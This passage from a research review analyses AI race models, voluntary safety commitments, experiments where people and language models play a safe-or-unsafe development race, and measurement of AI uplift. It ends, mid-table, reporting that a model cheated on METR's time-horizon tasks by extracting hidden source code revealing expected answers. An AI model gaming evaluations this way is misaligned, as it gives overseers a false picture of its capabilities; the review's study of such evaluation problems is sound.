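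If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing on the threshold forever. Below the same cutoff, joint racing is worth more to each firm than joint pacing. A firm that races can always secure at least the value of joint racing, because it sets the frontier itself and so faces the same danger whatever its rival does, while a slower rival only leaves it more profit. Either firm will therefore break away from pacing.

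If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Suppose a firm is on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that races no matter what. By slowing to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of yearly profit growth and avoids the hazard for that time. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β does not affect the choice. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is larger than the forgone growth.

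Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If α is 30 percent and β is 20 percent, this range runs from 5 to 15 percent a year. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one case Fudenberg and Koh compute, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

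In this middle range, the firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once either one stops. An escape clause in a risk-linked commitment is a milder, written version of this threat. It gives rivals a reason to keep their own promises, provided that a developer uses it only when a rival has actually broken one. A clause that a developer can invoke on suspicion alone could start the race that the threat is meant to prevent.

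Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the middle range falls from 5–15 percent to 2–6 percent. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms are already above the threshold, because they have to wait for safety to catch up and remain in danger while they wait. With the figures used here and a hazard of 8 percent, two level firms would wait only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years; otherwise they would do better to race. Firms may therefore refuse a commitment that starts to bind late, even at a hazard that would have kept them pacing from the beginning.

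In the rest of the analysis, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. They replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value, and the same cutoffs apply. More patient firms are then more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of the race.

### When firms disagree about the hazard

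Both firms in the model know the hazard, but real developers have only estimates. It seems to follow that developers may disagree about which case they are in, though Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse this. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 3 percent and the other at 8 percent. The first thinks racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. The second would like both to pace, but it expects the first to race. Since 8 percent is below the upper cutoff of 15 percent, the second should race as well, so the first firm's low estimate is enough to prevent pacing.

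An assessment that both firms trusted could solve this problem if it estimated the hazard at 8 percent, but an estimate of 3 percent would remove any chance of pacing. Better measurement makes restraint between competitors easier only when it raises the lowest estimate above the lower cutoff.

Even a trusted estimate of 8 percent leaves both outcomes possible. Each firm's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a public promise could help by leading each firm to expect the other to pace. This benefit of commitments would not depend on how good the tests are.

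### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A threat to race after a breach works only if the firm making it notices the breach in time, and AI companies often have internal models more advanced than their released ones. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival learns how capable a model is only when it is deployed, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create risk. A firm can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it builds in that time even if the rival then races too.

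Pacing is sustainable in the middle range only if the lag is short enough. With the figures used above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about three years at a hazard of 8 percent, one year at 6 percent, and six months at 5.5 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and possible above the upper cutoff with any lag. Whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also possible at every hazard, under a weaker definition of equilibrium.

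Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms may gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. In the static example, knowing about rivals' progress could be harmful, because developers that learn they are level with their rivals just before a final decision have a reason to cut corners. But firms that can keep watching each other can use the same knowledge to respond to a breach.

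### The prize and the uncounted hazard

Two firms may be able to hold each other back, but there are more than two leading developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs in the same takeoff scenario as the risk-ceiling model, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and safety research always gets 5 percent.

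The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals, who arrive at the same time, has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Labs race because arriving a month earlier is worth more to a single lab than to the industry. At the margin, it is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's stake, with 0.25 coming from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from being more likely to win the prize. A catastrophe would destroy three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own, so it will accept a month's delay only if that reduces cumulative hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so none loses ground in the contest, and all their losses count. They would then jointly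 accept another month of delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

In general, with N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a contest sensitivity κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, a racing lab requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

while a common rule requires only r. The table shows how the labs behave when Gan removes one or both causes of the gap.

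| Who sets the pace | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count the whole hazard from their own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing labs whose speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
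| A common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two causes multiply, so either one alone produces much slower development than both together. The share of the danger attributed to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the uncounted hazard is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of that gap. The average is 65 percent.

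### What one lab can achieve

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace and the others are free to respond, the other two labs cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value, a little restraint by one lab would instead make the others speed up.

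In the model, adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would use all their computing power not devoted to safety, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. These figures hold if the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five. This gives established companies an argument for having few competitors, which will add to the concerns of critics who think pacing would mainly protect incumbents.

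Gan also finds that, even without a common rule, labs would slow to the pace it would set if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move the shared frontier and its hazard for everyone. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Audits that leave speed free

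In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Audits might still reduce the danger by making labs devote more computing power to safety. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the labs stop serving customers and put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be only 4 percent. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls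 to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged pace.

The model does not cover how well the audits would work or what else they might achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor who told rivals about a lab's internal progress could help sustain pacing by shortening the lag. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may not have this effect.

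By Gan's reasoning, even if a risk-linked commitment required a lab to delay, the race would slow substantially only if the other labs had a similar obligation.

### How far the numbers depend on the calibration

Gan again takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculates how strong the contest must be for labs to choose that speed. The model therefore shows that discounting and the uncounted hazard could not produce such a fast race by themselves, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is this strong. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would spend 8 percent on capability research and take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

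The 69-month figure comes from the model and depends heavily on how little the labs lose by waiting. In the model, they discount the future at only 3 percent a year, and their payoff leaves out foreign competitors and revenue from customers along the way. If delay is limited to 12 months, even the best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

A lower risk estimate also narrows the difference. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent rather than 75, the common rule would stretch development to about 48 months, by Gan's formula, and reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the uncounted hazard matters more. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the assumed 50 percent share an equilibrium. Above both thresholds, competing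 labs still develop faster than a common rule would allow, but how much faster depends on the assumptions.

### How long a leader can wait alone

A developer with a clear lead can slow down for a time without being overtaken. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's figures for China to a model in which a country six months ahead can halt for about 12 months, twice its lead, before its rival catches up.

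Copying the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps most when the gap is wide. At the start, copying accounts for 81 percent of the rival's progress. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy and has to close the last part of the gap through its own slower research.

A domestic competitor may leave the leader much less time to pause, since it can have as many chips. With equal computing power, a rival six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Gan derives this figure for countries, but it suggests that a lab with well-equipped domestic competitors could not pause for a year without losing its lead, though such a pause looks feasible for a whole country.

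A leader's pause can still greatly reduce the risk while its lead lasts. In this scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause reduces it only slightly further, to 27 percent. This looks much better than the result for one of three evenly matched labs, partly because the leader here is more advanced and therefore more dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its development. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if that assumption holds, but 79 percent if the slower country goes on to complete its own development.

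A longer pause requires an agreement that each country can check. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units of value from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a secret advance that draws no response, and 1.0 if the other side discovers the advance in time and resumes the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, since 3.2 minus 32 percent of 2.2 is about 2.5. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time. After two years, a rival that was 12 months from catching up at the start would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of discovery, and at the costs Gan assumes, faster inspection stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this period to almost 32 months. The values and costs are illustrative, so the effect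 of cheaper inspection is more informative than the exact number of months.

### Sanctions for those who promise

A threat to resume racing punishes everyone, including the developer that carries it out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) considers sanctions aimed only at developers that break a promise. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize, and each can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster by a factor s, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour has done best.

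Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. If the probability of a setback is below 33 percent, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk. Above 78 percent, they choose safe work without any pressure. Between these values, they would all gain if everyone worked safely, but competition drives them towards unsafe work. Punishing all unsafe work would help in this middle range, but when punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, it also deters developers from taking risks that would benefit the group.

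Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise. Those that promise work safely only with a partner that has also promised, and unsafely with anyone else. Developers that refuse to promise therefore gain no advantage over those that do, and a sanction slows down any that break a promise. When the risk is in the middle range, most developers come to make promises, keep them and punish those that don't. When the risk is low, most make no promise and work fast, and nobody punishes them.

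Voluntary promises of restraint depend on sanctions that slow the offender much more than the punisher. In the favourable case, the offender's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher's falls from 1 to 0.7. When punishing slows both equally, some developers promise and then cheat. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, so that no developer has to slow down to punish another. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises need some form of enforcement to work. They also report that as the number of competitors grows, the range of conditions in which developers choose safety without pressure disappears.

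The model is less reassuring for catastrophic risks because it assumes that a setback destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, and it measures what is best for the group by developers' gains alone. If a disaster would also harm rivals and the public, unsafe work would stop being worthwhile at a lower level of risk, and it would be harder to justify not punishing developers that refuse to promise. Developers must also be able to tell when a partner has worked unsafely, which for AI companies again requires access inside the company.

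### What customers will pay for

Competition can encourage investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. In one of his examples, the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay for a safer model or train the model further themselves.

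These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, but taking those customers is a gain for the agency and not for the industry as a whole. The same business-stealing makes Gan's labs race, but here safety helps a firm win customers.

The company that provides the model may invest too little in safety. It bears none of the accident costs directly and benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. If it charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, it receives only half of what an improvement is worth to its customers. Each improvement serves every customer, so together they would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. A minimum safety standard can raise investment, although a very strict one may drive the provider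 out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The model covers errors frequent enough to show up in a business's costs, which become less frequent with more training data. Customer demand can therefore support a promise to prevent ordinary failures, but it gives a developer much less reason to accept a delay to prevent a catastrophe whose victims would mostly not be customers.

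### Where the models disagree

In all the race models, part of what a developer gains by speeding up comes at its rivals' expense, so each has less reason to hold back than the group does. The models differ on whether developers can still restrain themselves without a binding rule. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sometimes can, because each sees what the other is doing and can respond at any moment. Gan's labs choose their research shares only once, so a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because no lab could respond if another broke it. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they respond to each other's releases but see little of what happens before a release.

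Researchers also disagree about whether a second developer adds danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the most advanced firm's capability, so a follower that races to catch up while the leader waits adds no risk. In Gan's model, each lab's own research can cause a catastrophe, so a commitment that restrains only the leader would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Evidence on how much risk comes from developers just behind the frontier would help decide between these views and show how many companies a common rule needs to cover.

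In both race models, a developer that slows down has little opportunity to improve safety. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Gan's labs use the computing power they free up to serve customers. If a developer used that computing power for safety research instead, as in the single-lab models, slowing down could bring a larger benefit than in either race model.

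The cutoffs also reflect only firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. In their model, a hazard of 4 percent a year can be too low to make two profit-seeking firms slow down, even though the people exposed to it would have good reason to want them to.

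## Experiments with people and language models

The race models assume that each developer works out which choice benefits it most and makes that choice. Experimenters can test part of this assumption by paying people to play a simplified race, or a game in which a group must avoid a shared danger.

### A race with a hidden end

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player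 0.6. At the end, the player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The average length is nine rounds, although the instructions wrongly gave it as ten.

A setback wipes out everything a player has earned in the race. Only the winner can suffer one, or both players if they tie. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. If the maximum is 60 percent, for example, a winner who moved unsafely in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds, however many unsafe moves it made.

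The table shows the average earnings of players who make the same move in every round and how often the participants chose the unsafe move from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Participants' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
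| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player choosing between always developing safely and always developing unsafely earns more by matching the rival, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But players can also mix safe and unsafe moves, and one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize from a rival who makes none. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that single move carries only a 10 percent risk and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

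### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at the 90 percent level than at the 60 percent level, but people chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time in both treatments. At the 90 percent level, a winner who played unsafely that often had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

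People did move unsafely more often when the maximum was 10 percent, but that comparison is weak. The researchers added this treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two. South Africans made up 69 percent of its participants, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics and the influence of paired players on each other.

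A person's taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, also did not predict how that person would play. Players could see their accumulated risk on the screen in every round, yet raising its maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference. This is an argument for deciding in advance how to respond to a risk estimate, as a risk-linked commitment does, instead of trusting people to react to the number when they see it.

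The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe rather than safe. The type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows each pair its own general tendency to move unsafely, gives a ratio of only about 1.3, on the edge of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

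The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players moved safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory. They did not assign anyone to fall behind, so they cannot tell whether falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

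### When a promise leaves its holder behind

A player who kept a promise to develop safely while the rival did not would fall another half step behind each round and earn 5.4 units over nine rounds. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who matched the rival would earn 27.2 units on average, and if a rule held both players to safe moves, each would earn 59.

If people take more risks as they fall behind, a promise made by only one developer gets harder to keep with every round. Limiting how far that developer can fall behind should then help, for example by capping the length of the delay. If people mainly copy their rivals, a promise is most at risk when a rival first visibly cuts corners, and evidence that the rival is still holding back is more useful than a cap. An escape clause suits either explanation, but it also allows one developer's unsafe move to lead another to make one.

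Players in this experiment could not make promises, so it can show only the pressure that a promise would have to withstand. As in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary promises, a setback also harms only the player who has it. The loser of the game is therefore safe, whereas a real developer could still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a reckless rival.

### Language models in the same race

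In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their work. But the team reran the main statistical analysis on the public data and got almost identical results.

In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For three Gemini models, it ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

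A model's average can be close to people's even when it plays very differently. For people, the rival's last move was by far the most useful of five facts for predicting the next choice, with 48 percent of the predictive weight, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. People's sequences fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

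Some models responded to the danger far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe moves fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, but GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent at all three levels.

The wording of the prompt could matter even more. The researchers gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from cautious to risk-loving. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

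It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When they showed the model the immediate consequences of each move, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game was the same.

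The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Unlike the labs in Gan's model, neither became steadily less safe as rivals joined. But a larger group also changes the payoffs and the prompt, so these races don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, which would be needed to test Gan's model properly.

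The results of simulated races like these depend so much on the model and the prompt that they are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn against treating language models as replacements for human participants.

### Uncertainty about where the danger starts

In the race, danger grows a little with every unsafe move. Many risk-linked commitments instead treat danger as starting at a threshold, and the best evidence for that situation comes from games about climate policy.

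In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player had €11 and could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each player received 5 cents for every chip in the pool, including those put in by others. If the pool was below a threshold at the end, every player lost €15. Each player was given an extra €20 to cover this possible loss.

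Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everybody knows it. Not counting the extra €20, each player finishes with €12.50 if everyone contributes 15 chips, and €4 down if nobody contributes. If the others have each contributed 15, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents (€1 less the 5 cents it would have paid back) but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to hold one back.

In another case, the threshold is equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200, and the group is on course for 200. Holding back one chip still saves a player 95 cents, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. Every player has the same incentive to hold back, so cooperation breaks down, even though all of them would be better off if everyone contributed 20 chips.

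Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't do the same damage. If players know the threshold is 150 chips and the loss is between €10 and €20, they still lose €15 on average when they fall one chip short.

In general, if X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b what it pays back to its buyer, full contributions can hold as long as

range of possible thresholds ≤ X/(c − b).

Here that is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by running the game with narrower ranges and comparing the results with two of their earlier treatments. The table covers both experiments, with ten groups in each row.

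| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
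| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment had a 30 to 80 percent chance of escaping. In the 140–160 treatment, where the range is only ten chips wider, every group was certain to fail, since even the best group reached only 139. The players there had proposed a total of 161 chips on average and pledged about 151.

The players were somewhat more generous than the theory predicts, since self-interested players facing a wide range should contribute nothing. But the extra contributions came mostly from the cheap chips and were not enough to avoid the catastrophe. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, contributions rose by half, yet still no group avoided it.

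### What this means for measuring AI risk

In AI, the threshold corresponds to the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. If the comparison holds, developers could agree to stay below that level without first agreeing on how much damage a catastrophe would do. But if nobody knows where the level is, each developer can reason that its own next step will probably be harmless, and they may all go past it.

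It also suggests that better measurement may bring little restraint until it becomes quite precise. The precision needed depends on the stakes. A loss of €150 instead of €15 would, by the formula above, make cooperation possible over a range of about 158 chips, so groups could cooperate even if the threshold might lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this. A developer that expected to suffer badly in a catastrophe could therefore tolerate a vaguer threshold, while one that expected strangers to bear most of the harm would need a sharper one. Cheaper safeguards would have the same effect as a larger loss, because they reduce what a developer gains by holding back its share.

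When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single player gave much less than promised. Every group that was unsure about the size of the loss contributed at least 152 chips, which gave it a small margin. These results are a reason to build a buffer into a joint commitment even when everyone agrees on where the danger starts.

### A warning that comes partway

In those games, players decide once and know from the start how uncertain the threshold is. Developers make decisions over years, and their tests may improve as a danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this kind of situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round, and everyone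 lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group's total contributions fell below a threshold.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round 6, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132. Large uncertainty undermined cooperation when it never shrank, as in the earlier games. Learning that the range was $108–132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, but learning the wider range did not have this effect.

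This supports Barrett and Dannenberg's finding with a different game and different players. It also gives a reason not to rely on good tests that arrive late. Hurlstone and colleagues had expected that groups that contributed little at first might have too few rounds left to recover.

An intermediate target may help groups reach a final one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and others, in which groups that knew the final threshold also had to reach an intermediate one by the middle of the game. The added requirement modestly increased their chance of reaching the final threshold.

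### Pledges that nobody enforces

Players in all three threshold experiments could pledge how much they would give, but the pledges were not binding. When the threshold was known, almost all players kept their pledges, because breaking them would have cost more than it saved. When the threshold was very uncertain, players mostly used pledges to encourage others to contribute, and then gave less themselves.

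Pledges can help unequal players cooperate even when nobody enforces them. Tavoni and others ran a game with a known threshold, which Hurlstone and colleagues also describe. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum while three rich ones contributed nothing. When the players could then choose their own contributions, the rich ones kept giving much less. If the players could exchange pledges, the rich ones offered to make up the difference, the poor ones believed them, and groups avoided catastrophe much more often. Leading developers that have contributed less to safety than their rivals might similarly win cooperation by promising to do more, if everyone agrees on the danger point.

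For the harder case, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If a country loses more from exclusion than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as the others do, even if nobody can say exactly where the danger begins. They also cite earlier experiments in which communication increased cooperation when players could punish one another. This finding agrees with Han and colleagues' conclusion that promises need enforcement. However, none of the games described here let players bind themselves or make a formal promise conditional on what others did. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next.

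### From a spinning wheel to a company's policy

When the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set it in front of the players after they had made their decisions. Nobody could move it, dispute the result or design the test that found it. AI companies write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and can revise both. Even a precisely stated threshold will not help them in the way a known threshold helped the players unless rivals believe that the danger begins there. Similarly, Barrett and Dannenberg think climate negotiators wanted science to supply the threshold because one chosen by politicians would not have been credible.

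The players also agreed about the odds, because the experimenters told them what the odds were. Developers have only their own, differing estimates.

The stakes in these games were small. The race paid £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, and players in the first threshold game started with €31 in all. A board deciding whether to delay a model has far more money at stake, more time and expert advice, and investors to answer to. These differences could make a board more or less careful than a student, so the contrast between treatments is more likely to carry over to companies than the exact rates are. Other groups might need a different level of precision before they cooperate, but the incentive to free-ride when the threshold is vague comes from the structure of the game, so a board would face it too.

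## How precisely catastrophic risk can be measured

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, cooperation collapsed once the danger point could be about 7 percent above or below its expected value. Measurements of AI risk are far less precise. In the main results from 2025 and 2026, the upper end of each interval is at least three times the lower end, and the quantity measured is often something other than risk.

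Capability, uplift and residual risk are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do, such as the share of virology questions it answers correctly. Uplift is how much access to the model raises the chance of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. For example, a model might answer 80 percent of the questions and raise the success rate of novices attempting something dangerous from 2 percent to 3 percent, an increase of half. If safeguards keep nine in ten of those novices from getting the model's help, their average success rate is 2.1 percent, a twentieth higher than it would be without the model.

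Most frontier safety frameworks base their triggers on capability, although the reason to delay would be residual risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that capability scores often leave out how attackers behave and how the developer deploys the model.

### From written questions to the laboratory bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

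Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference is well within chance. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered novices somewhat or made them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

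The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Its planners had assumed success rates of 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, an 80 percent chance would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

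Whether such a trial can support a commitment depends on the threshold the commitment sets. Suppose a developer had promised to delay if a model raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. A standard calculation puts the difference between the two groups between 10 points in the internet group's favour and 7 points in the models' favour, so the developer would not have had to delay. If the threshold had instead been a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial could not have shown whether it was met, because a rise of that size falls within the range.

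Written tests suggested greater risk from the same generation of models. In July 2025, while the trial was running, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that every model it compared on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, including the already old GPT-4o, beat the average human score. A commitment triggered at that score would have taken effect long before any uplift in laboratory work was detectable.

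The trial may still understate the danger. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image to them, and nobody could work on the tasks outside the sessions. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also published it six months after the laboratory work ended, when newer models were already on sale.

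### One model, three time horizons

Capability itself can be hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

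| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
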